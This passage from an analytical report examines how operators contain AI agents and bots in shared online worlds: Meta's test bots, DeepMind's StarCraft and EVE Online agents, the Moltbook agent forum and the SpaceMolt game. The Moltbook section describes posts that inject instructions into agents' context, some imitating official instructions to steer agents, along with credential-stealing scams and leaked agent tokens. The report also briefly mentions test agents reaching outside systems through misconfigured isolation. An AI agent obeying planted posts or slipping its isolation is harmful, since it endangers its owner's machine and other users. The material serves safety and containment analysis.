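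WW also supports a much larger system for Meta's employees, the Test Universe. It contains only test users, whose accounts employees have been able to take over since November 2022. Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* that by August 2023, the Test Universe had 82,177 test users and more than 21,000 employees had used it. WW has the test users post, comment and send messages every day so that employees find recent activity. Meta released the Test Universe first to small groups of engineers and then gradually to everyone else, much as Linden Lab does with server updates.

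Employees can switch between their personal and test accounts with a single click. Someone who forgets to switch could send a test post to their real friends, a mistake that no restriction on bots can prevent.

Alshahwan and colleagues also tested whether the history WW creates is useful. They ran an automatic testing program on five Meta apps, once with empty accounts and once with accounts that already had friends, posts and messages. Across ten versions of each app, the program found 260 crashes with the empty accounts and 560 with the others, an increase of 115%. But 266 of the 300 additional crashes were in Facebook's Android app. In the other four apps combined, the number rose 24%, from 140 to 174.

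A test account's history can become less realistic with use. After many automatic tests, for example, the account may have no unread messages left, so further tests can't reach the code that handles them. Meta therefore retires these accounts after a certain number of uses.

In 2025, Meta's researchers still described this kind of testing as part of the company's work. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) add in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* that the correct result for one user may contradict the correct result for another. For instance, a private message should be visible to its recipient but not to a third bot that tries to read it.

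### How much isolation real infrastructure needs

Meta's 2020 post says that WW-style simulations can involve thousands or even millions of bots. More bots can expose rarer faults, but they also have more chances to get past the barriers. If one bot action in ten million affected a real user, and each bot took 100 actions a day, this would happen about once every 100 days with 1,000 bots and ten times a day with a million.

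The 2020 paper is a research agenda and does not report a measured rate of isolation failures. By the same calculation as for a trial of agents, Facebook would need about 30 million actions without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in ten million breaks isolation. It would also need a reliable way to recognise a failure. Alshahwan and colleagues later describe the test users as completely isolated from real users, but their experiment measured code coverage and crashes, not isolation.

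Facebook could have avoided many of these risks with a fully separate instance, like those DeepMind uses for its game-playing agents. But maintaining a complete, current copy of Facebook would be far harder than starting another copy of a game, and an incomplete copy might not reproduce some of the faults. WW has several overlapping barriers between bots and users' data. How it protects the shared servers is much less clear, even though failures there can affect people whose data no bot has touched.

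*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures in another Meta system, which tests changes to the software that recommends content. The system sends recorded user requests to a new version of a service. That version doesn't serve users, but it may still call other services that do.

In one case, the recorded requests repeatedly triggered a hidden bug in a shared content-ranking service, and its workers, the running copies of the program, began to crash. Automatic alarms quickly detected the crashes but couldn't show which experiment was causing them. In another case, a new version sent badly formatted data to a shared prediction service, and some of the service's workers couldn't handle requests until someone restarted them. Test traffic also distorted measurements of shared services, as bot activity could in WW. Privacy rules control who can see data, so they would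 not have prevented these failures, which came from the load or format of the requests.

Meta now sends some test traffic to separate copies of the shared services. For the ranking service that Nadgowda and colleagues measured, the copies use less than 1% of the capacity of the originals. Over 90 days, workers in the copies stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the workers that serve users. These real failures are stronger evidence of isolation than a promise would be.

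Some services are too expensive to copy or depend on data that changes too quickly. For these, Meta uses monitors that stop an experiment after several bad readings in a row. Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. But they can't prevent a single bad request from disabling a worker, because they react only after the damage has begun.

Meta therefore also limits how many workers an experiment can reach. Suppose a service has 1,000 workers and handles a million requests a minute. An experiment that sends one harmful request to each worker adds only 0.1% to the traffic but can disable the whole service. If the experiment can reach only 20 workers, the other 980 keep running, however many harmful requests it sends.

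## DeepMind's agents in StarCraft II and EVE Online

In 2019, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, entered an agent called AlphaStar in ranked online matches of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight. For EVE Online, a space game whose players have shared one universe since 2003, it plans to start with a separate copy that has no players. This keeps the agents further from the public than Facebook's bots, which run on the live platform. Agents need more separation in EVE Online than in StarCraft II because a mistake in EVE Online can affect other players for years, while a StarCraft match is soon over.

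### AlphaStar on the ranked ladder

StarCraft II has a ranked ladder, which pairs players of similar skill and adjusts their ratings after each match. In July 2019, Blizzard announced that experimental versions of AlphaStar would soon join the ladder in Europe. Synced (2019) reported that players could opt in by clicking a button, after which any opponent might be AlphaStar. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, they could change this choice at any time. AlphaStar would play a small number of matches for a limited period, all one against one, so no player would have to rely on it as a teammate.

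AlphaStar played anonymously because DeepMind wanted to measure it against players' usual mix of strategies, and people who knew they were facing a program might have tried something unusual. Blizzard wouldn't say when the agent was playing. This secrecy made it harder for players to report faults, since an army that stood still might have belonged to a person who had stepped away. But DeepMind didn't have to rely on reports, because it could study recordings of the matches.

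DeepMind also limited how quickly AlphaStar could act, because a program that gives hundreds of precise orders a second could win through speed alone, even with poor plans. After consulting professional players, the lab capped the agent's effective actions both per minute and per second, more tightly than in its demonstration matches that January. With only a cap of, say, 300 actions a minute, an agent could rest for 50 seconds and use all 300 in the last ten, during a decisive battle. A second cap of, say, eight actions a second would prevent this. AlphaStar also saw the game through a camera view like a human player's and could send units only to places within that view. These limits made the contest fairer, but they were not meant to protect the servers or other players.

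AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top league of the StarCraft II ladder, in 2019 (Moufarek and Bolton, *From Atari to EVE Online*, 2026). It was contained mainly by the game's format. Each match is a short-lived instance in which both players start with new armies, which the server discards at the end. If AlphaStar had frozen or exploited a bug, it would have spoiled one match for one volunteer.

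Ratings did carry over from one match to the next, and results against AlphaStar counted as normal. If the agent's rating was too low for its skill and a player unfairly lost 25 points to it, the ladder would then pair that player with slightly weaker opponents. The player would win more often and regain most of the points over the following matches, without anyone having to find and correct the loss.

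AlphaStar didn't learn from its ladder matches either. DeepMind had trained it on replays of human games and on matches against itself. The lab tested several versions, but each version stayed the same throughout testing.

### Three steps towards the live universe

EVE Online has between 200,000 and 300,000 monthly users, according to *Google's DeepMind to train AI on player actions in quarter-million-player MMORPG* (Tom's Hardware). Players run the game's economy themselves, trading across thousands of star systems, and they form alliances and fight wars over territory. In 2026, DeepMind bought a minority stake in the game's developer, Fenris Creations, formerly CCP Games.

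Moufarek and Bolton of DeepMind set out the plan on 21 August 2026. The research begins in an offline instance of EVE Online, separate from live players. It then moves to EVE Frontier, a newer game from the same studio, to study how people and agents can coexist in a persistent world. DeepMind would consider bringing agents to the live version of EVE Online, and to a related shooting game called EVE Vanguard, only "when capabilities are mature".

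The offline work started first. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind takes a stake in EVE Online studio* reports that DeepMind runs its copy of the game on a local server, and Fenris said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that the offline versions have no connection to Tranquility, the live server. If so, an agent can flood its own market with worthless ore or overload its own server without any player noticing. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that agents in tests that year reached outside systems because their isolation was misconfigured, so DeepMind needs to check the separation regularly.

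### Trading against a recording

An offline universe has no customers or enemies unless somebody supplies substitutes, which can be scripts, other agents or records of what real players did. According to Tom's Hardware, Fenris has said that DeepMind will first study player behaviour on isolated servers. Fenris hasn't explained which records the agents will use.

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has already tried the method with EVE Online's market. Dutchcowboys' *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden* describes a simulator that replayed historical buy and sell orders, so that agents could trade without affecting real players. Each agent started with 3 billion ISK, the game's currency. Over nine simulated two-week periods, Claude Fable 5 earned an average return of 43%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 earned about 4%. The successful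 agents mostly bought goods cheaply and resold them at a small margin. They were much worse at predicting which goods would rise in price, and even the best model made a profit in only about half of the tests of that skill.

At 43% every two weeks, 3 billion ISK would grow to more than 300 billion in half a year. Live traders would probably not allow that for long, because they would notice the competition and change their prices. Traders in a recording can't react. If the records include an offer of 1,000 units of cheap ore, ten agents in ten separate simulations can each buy all of it. In the live universe, the first agent would get the ore, and the other nine might start bidding against each other and could push up the price for everyone.

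People would also try to exploit the agents. EVE Online is known for players who succeed through deceit and scams. An agent that buys any ship advertised below a certain price might do well offline for months, but once real players worked out its rule, they could advertise ships with the expensive parts missing. Other players might hunt the agents for sport or refuse to trade with them.

In a shared economy, an opt-in button can't shield players from the effects of agents. A StarCraft player who didn't opt in would never meet AlphaStar, but an EVE player who avoids every agent still pays prices that agents have helped to set. If 100 agents mine ore around the clock, they work as many hours as 1,200 people who each play two hours a day. Human miners may then get less for their ore.

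### EVE Frontier and its resets

EVE Frontier would let agents meet real players in a world that its developer regularly wipes. CCP Games' *EVE Frontier Enters Cycle 4* (2025) announced a full reset on 10 December 2025, and Bleeding Cool's *EVE Frontier Cycle 7* reports another on 29 September 2026. The three cycles between those dates average about 14 weeks each. An agent that corners the fuel market should lose its monopoly by the next reset.

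Resetting the game doesn't reset the agents, however. DeepMind wants to study memory and continual learning, so an agent that has learned a harmful trick could repeat it on the first day of the new cycle unless DeepMind also restores an earlier version of the agent.

Regular resets can also hide slow damage. If agents acquired an extra 0.1% of all the money in the game each week, they would gain 1.4% in 14 weeks, which few players would notice. In EVE Online, which has run continuously for more than 20 years, they would gain 26% in five years.

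EVE Frontier's game director, known as FC Goodfella, has come closest to publishing limits on agents. BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier’s game director is thinking about AI agents* reports that he wants agents to spend the same energy and fuel as people, and to explore and take risks to find out what is happening around them. The article calls this "more a manifesto than a blueprint".

Fuel costs would stop an agent that wastes its resources, but not one that makes a profit. If an agent earns enough on each trip to buy 12 units of fuel for every 10 it burns, its fuel supply grows by 20% per trip and doubles in about four. A computing budget or a rate limit doesn't grow with the agent's income. Fuel also may not limit actions that don't require flying, such as sending thousands of chat messages.

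Goodfella also hopes to discourage people from playing several characters at once by making flight and combat require constant attention. This may work less well against programs. In Anthropic's second experiment, four Claude agents played EVE Frontier as a team, each with its own character and ship. Combat was too fast for the language model, so the agents wrote software that responded to attacks automatically. According to Dutchcowboys, one team completed its first major tasks within 12 hours without losing a ship, but no team built the large warship that was the final goal.

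Other operators may follow DeepMind. Fenris has begun talks with other AI laboratories and plans to open its research on agents in EVE Frontier more widely, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Former Icelandic minister joins Fenris Creations to lead AI partnerships*. DeepMind's plan covers only its own agents, so Fenris has to set any limits that apply to every operator's agents.

Fenris would also need to know which accounts belong to agents. DeepMind's general game-playing agent, SIMA 2, plays from the screen image using ordinary keyboard and mouse controls. If DeepMind used a similar agent in EVE, the server couldn't easily distinguish it from a person unless its account was labeled.

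### No test for "mature"

Moufarek and Bolton don't say what agents must achieve before moving from one stage to the next. They also set no limits on the number of agents or the speed of their actions, and they don't describe a rollback procedure. The word "mature" is ambiguous too, because an agent can be very good at a game and still be unsafe for the people it plays with.

Four DeepMind agents finished Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building, in 27 hours but died 605 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. On average, each agent died about once every 11 minutes. These deaths waste little except time if the agents play alone, but in EVE Online, an agent that died while carrying an alliance's cargo could lose months of other people's work. EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?* describes a 320-kilometre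 race for AI pilots. Winning a race shows that an agent can fly, but the decision to release it also depends on how it treats other ships.

A more useful criterion would specify a particular fault and an acceptable rate for it. If 50 agents ran for a whole 98-day cycle without that fault, the formula for trial length given earlier would put its rate below one in about 39,000 agent-hours, with 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes the agents stay the same. AlphaStar did, but an agent that keeps learning after a trial may develop faults the tested version didn't have. DeepMind could stop the learning before each release, but then it couldn't study continual learning among live players, which is one of its reasons for choosing EVE.

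Who decides that the agents are ready also matters, because DeepMind owns part of Fenris and both companies benefit if the project succeeds. Fenris has started talks with AI safety institutes and regulators, who could provide an outside opinion. But PocketGamer.biz describes these as talks about research and mentions no power to delay a release.

Fenris has given more detail about Aura Guidance, a simpler system already in EVE Online that answers new players' questions. According to Moufarek and Bolton, it uses Gemini, Google's family of AI models. It gives advice but doesn't act in the game, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. CCP Games described it as a prototype and said that it would randomly assign new players either to a group with the tool or to a control group without it. PC Gamer's *EVE Online rolls out 'AI-powered assistance feature' for new players* reports that the studio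 will end the programme if the tool doesn't make people more likely to keep playing. Players can also switch the tool off.

The studio built Aura Guidance from historical data. It analysed 5.8 million messages sent to the game's help channel between January and September 2025 and found 706,000 genuine questions, according to CCP Games' *EVE Evolved*. The most common question appeared only 176 times. Checking the answers to the 100 most common questions before release would cover at most 2.5% of the total, so a trial with real players is hard to avoid.

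The studio's executive producer told players that the tool is "not generative AI", but DeepMind says it uses Gemini. He may have meant only that the tool doesn't create art or other game content. The studio's criterion could also miss harm from wrong answers, since a player who loses a ship because of one may keep playing. Even so, the studio chose a comparison group and a reason to stop before the trial began, while DeepMind's plan for agents includes neither.

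### Reversing a bad trade

Suppose a trading agent on the live server misplaces a decimal point at noon and sells a warehouse full of minerals at a hundredth of the usual price. The buyer uses the minerals to build ships, then sells some of the ships and loses others in battle. If the buyer trades with three people in the next hour, each of them trades with three more in the hour after that, and so on, the minerals or the profits from them will have reached 363 other people by five o'clock.

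Fenris could restore the whole universe to its state at noon, but everyone would lose five hours of play. Rolling back only one star system, as Linden Lab does with single regions of Second Life, would erase less, but it would return the minerals to the warehouse while the ships made from them were still flying in a neighboring system.

Tracing the sales and reversing them one by one would affect fewer people. But the minerals in a destroyed ship no longer exist, and an alliance may have used the cheap ships to win a war. The sales records also wouldn't identify a miner who saw the price collapse and sold all her equipment.

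Catching the sale before the minerals changed hands would be easier. Fenris could cap the value of goods an agent may sell in an hour, which would reduce the loss from a single mistake. It could also hold an agent's unusually cheap sales for an hour before delivery. Staff who noticed the price by one o'clock could then cancel the sale and refund a single buyer.

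## Moltbook: an open launch and a 44-hour shutdown

Moltbook is a forum where only AI agents may post. It opened on 28 January 2026 to agents from any operator, without an offline stage like the one DeepMind plans for EVE Online. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. By 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day, and the site soon claimed 1.5 million agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), written in February, reports more than two million.

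### How agents joined and what they read

To add an agent to Moltbook, its owner tells it to read an instruction file on the site. The agent then registers itself and receives a link for its owner to claim the account and a token, a secret code that it sends with every request. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) explains that the agent runs on the owner's computer or server. Moltbook only receives and stores the text.

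Moltbook therefore has less control over agents than LambdaMOO and Second Life have over users' programs, which run on their servers. It can refuse an agent's requests and delete its posts, but it can't pause the agent or limit how much computing power it uses.

Moltbook was built around OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act as an agent on a computer. OpenClaw wakes the agent on a schedule that users call a heartbeat. At first, Moltbook's instructions required at least four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent reads some posts, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant again.

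Text that an agent reads enters the same model context as its owner's instructions. Pirch and colleagues found this weakness in all the agent programs they examined. The security company 10a Labs (2026) points out in *When Agents Talk* that OpenClaw agents can also have lasting access to local files, install new skills from outside sources and run commands on their host machine. A stranger's post about a better way to organise files could therefore lead an agent to change something on that machine.

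New accounts didn't need a reputation to reach other agents. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post for the first time, the post had fewer than ten upvotes in 85.9% of cases. So agents were mostly responding to new posts.

### An open database and unlimited accounts

Moltbook's founder said he had left all of the site's coding to AI. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key to its main database in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may see or change each record. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that these rules were missing, so anyone could read and change the whole database.

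The database held tokens for about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. It also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to other services. 404 Media also reported the vulnerability, which another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found independently.

Write access to the database was more dangerous for the agents than read access. An outsider could alter a popular post that thousands of agents would read, and a rate limit on new posts would not have prevented this. Wiz confirmed the vulnerability by changing an existing post on the live site.

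Wiz counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit registration, so anyone could create millions of accounts with a simple program. Neowin mentions one case of more than 400,000. A few people could have created most of the accounts, so the average of 88 may not represent a typical owner. Some accounts may never have had an owner on record.

A staged release would have helped because the database was just as open with 100 agents as with 1.5 million, so a reviewer could have found the fault just as quickly. Even if nobody had found it, the fault would have exposed only 100 tokens.

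### Taking the site offline

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook protected the tokens at 23:29, but Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit posts. Moltbook blocked those edits at 00:44 and fixed the last flaw at 01:00, less than three hours after the report.

Closing the database didn't disable tokens that somebody had already copied. According to Li, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's token before it reopened on 3 February.

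Li gives inconsistent dates for the shutdown. In the paper's methods section, it runs from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would make it 43 hours and 50 minutes. The later start also fits other evidence, since 10a Labs recorded posts on the evening of 31 January and Wiz was still testing the live site after midnight. Neither start date fits Li's count of 101 comments by four busy accounts on 2 February.

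The reset made every copied token useless. It also locked out all agents until they had new tokens, so an agent whose owner had forgotten about it should have stayed out. The platform can't stop programs on other people's computers, so this was about as complete a shutdown as it could manage.

But the agents kept running, along with anything they had installed on a stranger's advice. Any bad advice an agent had saved in its notes was still there when its owner entered the new token. Agents had also shared keys to other services in private messages. The company couldn't reset those keys, so each owner had to cancel them separately.

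The new tokens didn't repair the forum's records either. Wiz warned that all posts, votes and scores from the time when outsiders could change them were in doubt. Moltbook could have restored an earlier copy, but if the database had been open since the launch, it couldn't be sure that any copy was unaltered.

The shutdown affected every agent, whether or not anyone had misused its token, whereas Airlock is designed to cut off only the agents that a fault has reached. Making every owner reconnect may also have increased the share of promotional posts, which Li found rose from 20.1% before the shutdown to 28.0% after it. Li suggests that owners with something to sell were the quickest to return.

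### Four accounts on 5 February

Two days after Moltbook reopened, four accounts flooded it with comments. They wrote 131,399 (32.4%) of the 405,707 comments Li had collected by then. Of those with a usable timestamp, 118,199 dated from 5 February, an average of 1.4 a second for the whole day.

When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, although their comments varied more than those of other accounts, which could be a sign that several people ran them.

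New tokens did not prevent this because the accounts needed only valid tokens. A rate limit would have helped more. If Moltbook had allowed each account one comment every 20 seconds, the four accounts could have written at most 17,280 comments that day, about 85% fewer. But registration was free, so the same operator could have made up the difference with about 24 more accounts.

The 32% figure covers only the period up to 5 February. Agents wrote about 3.86 million comments in the first two weeks, and 131,399 is 3.4% of that. Li writes that the accounts' share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened, but doesn't describe the intervention. Li also changed the sampling method at that point to favour posts with many comments. The four accounts mostly commented on posts with few upvotes, so the new sample may have missed some of their later activity.

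### Did the humans return first?

Li used the shutdown to study how much of Moltbook's activity came from agents acting on their own. The method relies on the heartbeat. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any time. For each author, Li calculates the coefficient of variation:

**CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ average interval.**

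If an agent's posts are always four hours apart, its CoV is zero. If the intervals are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still four hours but the CoV is 1.3. Li classifies authors with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of authors had posted too little to classify, so the human-influenced group makes up less than a tenth of all authors.

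The main test of the method came when Moltbook reopened. Among authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were classed as human-influenced, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that human-influenced agents came back first.

But the shutdown could have produced much of this difference by itself. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and its record contains nine four-hour intervals and one of 44 hours because the site was offline. The average interval is eight hours and the standard deviation is 12, so the CoV is 1.5 and the agent counts as human-influenced. Even if the agent kept to its schedule for the whole two weeks, with about 73 regular intervals, its CoV would be just over 1.

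Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the shutdown. Any author who posted both before and after it would have a long interval spanning the shutdown. Early returners probably include many such authors, while the overall figure also includes authors who posted only before or only after the shutdown.

The comparison is also out of date. Both percentages come from the 7 February version, in which Li classified authors with as few as three posts. The revised paper raises the overall share of human-influenced authors to 54.8% but still compares the early returners with the old 36.9%.

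The reasoning also has a problem. If every agent needed a person to enter a new token, an early return shows that its owner was paying attention, but the agent may have chosen its own posts before and after the shutdown. Elsewhere in the revised paper, Li gives the opposite order, saying that scheduled agents needed no manual work and resumed before people did. From 3 to 6 February, 47.9% of active authors were in the autonomous class.

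Timing can mislead even without a shutdown. Agents decide on each visit whether to post. If an agent visits at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, its CoV will be about √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its visits would have a CoV of 0.71, too high to be classed as autonomous, even if its owner never interferes. A person who schedules advertisements every hour would look autonomous, as Li partly acknowledges.

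The other evidence for the method is inconclusive. In the first version, irregular authors were somewhat more likely to have owners with no followers on X and to write promotional posts. In the revision, timing had no significant connection with either the owners' accounts or the content. Li takes this to mean that the measures capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but it leaves the shutdown as the main support for the method.

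Li also argues that people started Moltbook's most famous topics, such as claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. Li's evidence is that none of six topics began with an author classified as autonomous, but only four of the six first authors could be classified. If 15.3% of authors are autonomous, four authors chosen at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847^4 ≈ 0.51).

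The topics did become rarer after the shutdown. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.14% in the first version of Li's analysis, and to 0.06% after Li added five more days of data. That looks more like a gradual decline in interest than a sudden stop when people lost access. The phrase "my human", which Moltbook's instructions suggested to agents, also became much rarer.

Wiz showed that people could post through agents' accounts, which is a better reason to doubt that agents wrote everything. How often people did this is unknown.

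### Thousands of posts in minutes

For a platform trying to contain harmful posts, who wrote them matters less than what other agents do with them. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts made by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February. Using a language model, it classified 41,793 of them (18.28%) as harmful.

| Class | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, such as insults and harassment | 8,453 | 3.70% |
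| Manipulative, such as false authority or urgency | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal credentials | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but without a class | 513 | 0.22% |

The manipulative posts make up most of the total, but their classification is the least certain. When experts checked about 400 of the model's decisions, they disagreed with it most often about this class, and 10a Labs warns that the class may be too broad. Toxic and malicious posts together come to 5.2%. The classification of malicious posts is more certain because a security specialist reviewed them.

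At that rate, an agent that reads 50 random posts has about a 53% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. Avoiding certain boards wouldn't have helped much, because harmful posts appeared in ordinary discussions about trading and tools. 10a Labs measured what agents could encounter but not how many of them followed a harmful instruction.

The fastest flood of posts came on 31 January, before the shutdown, when one account published 4,999 posts in one minute. At the average rate of the posts that 10a Labs collected, that many would have taken about nine hours. An agent that read the newest 50 posts just then might have seen only one slogan, repeated. That account and another, probably run by the same operator, published 7,179 posts that day in two campaigns. To get agents to upvote posts and follow accounts, the second campaign included text that imitated official instructions.

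Blocking individual accounts would have worked well against some of this material. The two largest groups of similar malicious posts together made up 11.5% of the malicious class, and each came from only two accounts. The third-largest group made up 3.3% but came from 112 accounts.

### A test for machines, and the site in October 2026

In early February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let software in and keep people out. 10a Labs notes that people can solve it by hand or have a language model do it, then post whatever they like. The puzzle also doesn't stop an agent whose owner has told it to send spam. SpaceMolt, a game for agents, relies more on limiting how often they can act.

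Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Owners now claim an account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X. On 1 October, the site reported 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000 (7.3%) were verified and linked to a person. If an unverified agent causes trouble, Moltbook can block it but may not know which other accounts belong to the same owner.

In Exame's analysis of 24,538 posts, ten accounts wrote 52% of the sample from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the early weeks. The rules still allow a few accounts to dominate the forum, although this doesn't show that their posts are harmful.

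Moltbook's documentation now recommends that agents return every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, while the old minimum interval of four hours allowed six visits. More frequent visits give agents more chances to read a bad instruction and the platform less time to remove it before most agents have seen it.

The agents' conversations have become more technical, according to Exame. Posts about consciousness fell from 5.4% of its early sample to 1.1%, while those about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. One popular subject in September was what happens to a queued action when the agent loses permission to carry it out. Resetting an agent's Moltbook token would not cancel an action queued on another service.

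## SpaceMolt: three outages in a game played by AI agents

SpaceMolt is a persistent space game whose players are all AI agents. They mine, trade, fight and form alliances across about 500 star systems, while their operators mostly watch. The game opened on 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook. It controls its agents more tightly than Moltbook does by letting each one change the world only once every ten seconds. Even so, it suffered three outages in five days that April.

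The number of agents had been growing quickly. By 18 February, 1,663 had registered and a little over 370 had been online at once, according to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026). SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) reports that about 700 were usually online in March. SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026) puts the number at 1,100 to 1,400 in mid-April, a week before the first outage.

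Nearly all the evidence about the outages comes from the game's developers, and AI wrote part of it. They produced the main account, SpaceMolt's *Welcome to AI Tech Debt* (2026), with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had other copies of Claude check it against their records. They also generated the March and April posts with Claude, and admit in them that they couldn't verify every detail. The server's code appears to be closed, so outsiders can't inspect the changes the developers cite. PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* covered the game independently, but about two months before the outages. The developers explain the faults clearly enough for readers to check the arithmetic, although some of their numbers are inconsistent.

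### One change every ten seconds

As on Moltbook, the agents run on their operators' computers. SpaceMolt recommends connecting them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that presents a server's commands to a language model as tools. Operators can also use ordinary web requests, or a connection that stays open so the server can send updates immediately. To register an agent, the operator needs a code from an account on the game's website, so SpaceMolt can usually tell which agents belong to the same account.

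The game advances in time steps of about ten seconds. SpaceMolt's *Connections & Sessions* explains that each player can make one change per step, such as mining ore, selling it or attacking a ship. The server keeps the agent's request open until the result is ready. An agent can make at most about 8,640 changes a day, and 1,000 agents can make up to about 100 changes a second on average.

Commands that only read information, such as checking a ship's status, don't count towards this limit. After the April outages, a SpaceMolt reference still described them as unlimited. The newer connection guide mentions a limit on queries per IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) but doesn't give a figure.

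The server allows each IP address 30 attempts a minute to log in, register or start a session. Repeated violations lead to lockouts that start at two minutes and rise to 30 minutes. The server also disconnects agents that read their messages too slowly, because the unsent messages take up its memory.

### 20 April: reading prices while they changed

Alliances in SpaceMolt, called factions, keep shared records of market prices. When an agent asked for these prices, the server locked the record so that no other task could use it, found the prices, and released the lock. It then converted the prices into text to send to the agent, but other tasks could write new prices into the same record during the conversion.

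The server is written in the programming language Go, which stops a program when it detects one task reading this kind of record while another is changing it. The crash therefore disconnected everyone, including agents that had never asked for a price. The developers fixed the bug by making the server copy the prices before releasing the lock and then convert the copy.

Such a fault can stay hidden while a world is small, because it appears only when a read and a write overlap, which happens less often with fewer agents. If a faction of ten agents had one such collision every 100 days, a faction of 100 equally active agents would have about one a day, because there would be ten times as many reads and each would have ten times as many writes to collide with.

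SpaceMolt had dealt with similar faults earlier that month. On 11 April, the developers made three fixes in a row to protect players' data, each time finding another part of the program that the previous fix had missed. On 8 April, they repaired a fix that had stopped the server from starting. The start-up code had taken a lock and then called a function that waited for the same lock, so it waited forever. A comment elsewhere in the file contained a warning about this, but an AI reviewer that reads only the changed lines wouldn't see it.

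### 23 April: saving everyone's playing time

About once a minute, SpaceMolt's server updated the total playing time of every agent online and immediately wrote it to the database. This is trivial for one agent, but 1,000 agents produce 1,000 writes a minute, or 1.44 million a day. yduJ had similarly warned LambdaMOO's builders about tasks that seem harmless individually.

The writes also came in bursts of more than 200, which repeatedly pushed the database's processor to full load. That size fits the server's schedule of saving each agent's playing time every six time steps. If the saves were spread evenly across those steps, 1,200 agents would produce 200 writes per step. (The developers also mention 200 writes a minute, which is too low for 1,000 agents.) With the 370 agents online in February, each burst would have contained only about 60 writes.

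The developers fixed the problem by changing one setting from "true" to "false", so that the server no longer saved playing time immediately. The code that caused the outage was old, and the growing number of agents had exposed the fault. Reviewing that week's changes would therefore not have revealed it.

### 24 April: 2,300 calls for help

Agents sometimes run out of fuel far from a station and need another player to rescue them. At first, a stranded agent could pay to post a rescue mission at a nearby station. Rescuers often helped without collecting the reward, so SpaceMolt dropped this system. After that, a distress call added a rescue mission to the list of every player within a few jumps (links between star systems). This led to more successful rescues, but it also seems to have made distress calls free.

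One player then sent 2,300 distress calls, each of which created about 25 missions:

**2,300 × 25 = 57,500 missions.**

This matches the developers' report of more than 50,000 active missions. About 13,000 of these belonged to players who never moved or accepted them. The server had only 4 gigabytes of memory and ran out, and each restart loaded 65,000 abandoned missions back from the database. The calculation doesn't account for all 65,000, so some may have come from other players' calls.

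According to SpaceMolt, the calls came within "a short period", but the player may not have broken the limit of one change per time step. SpaceMolt's current instructions for agents list a distress call as a change. If the same rule applied in April, the 2,300 calls took at least 23,000 seconds, or almost six and a half hours. The player could have caused the outage without exceeding the limit, because each call counted as one change even though it created 25 missions.

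### What each part of the fix does

The developers released a fix the same day. Players would have to wait an hour between distress calls, according to SpaceMolt's *Patch Notes* (2026). At that rate, one agent would need about 96 days to send 2,300. But the wait applies to each agent separately, so an operator with 100 agents could still send 2,400 calls a day. At 25 missions per call, those calls would create 60,000 missions, slightly more than the original player created.

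The fix also reduced the range of a call from eight jumps to five. SpaceMolt's galaxy is roughly a disc, so the number of systems within range should grow approximately with the square of the distance. Five jumps would then cover about 39% as many systems as eight (25 ÷ 64), and a call that used to reach 25 players would reach about ten.

Distress calls now go only to online players. Offline players couldn't help, and their missions could remain indefinitely because the old clean-up apparently depended on players moving. The server now also removes old missions periodically, whether or not their recipients move.

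The original code stored each mission's expiry date inside a larger block of data, so the database had to search every mission to find the expired ones. The developers gave the date its own column and added an index so the database could find expired missions directly.

Finally, the server no longer gives a player several copies of the same distress call. This change alone could have prevented most of the damage, if the server treats repeated calls from one stranded agent as the same call. 2,300 calls would then leave only 25 active missions, provided they went to the same 25 players each time.

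The expiry date limits how many missions can build up over time. If calls arrive at a steady rate, and nobody completes a mission early,

**active missions = calls per hour × missions per call × hours until expiry.**

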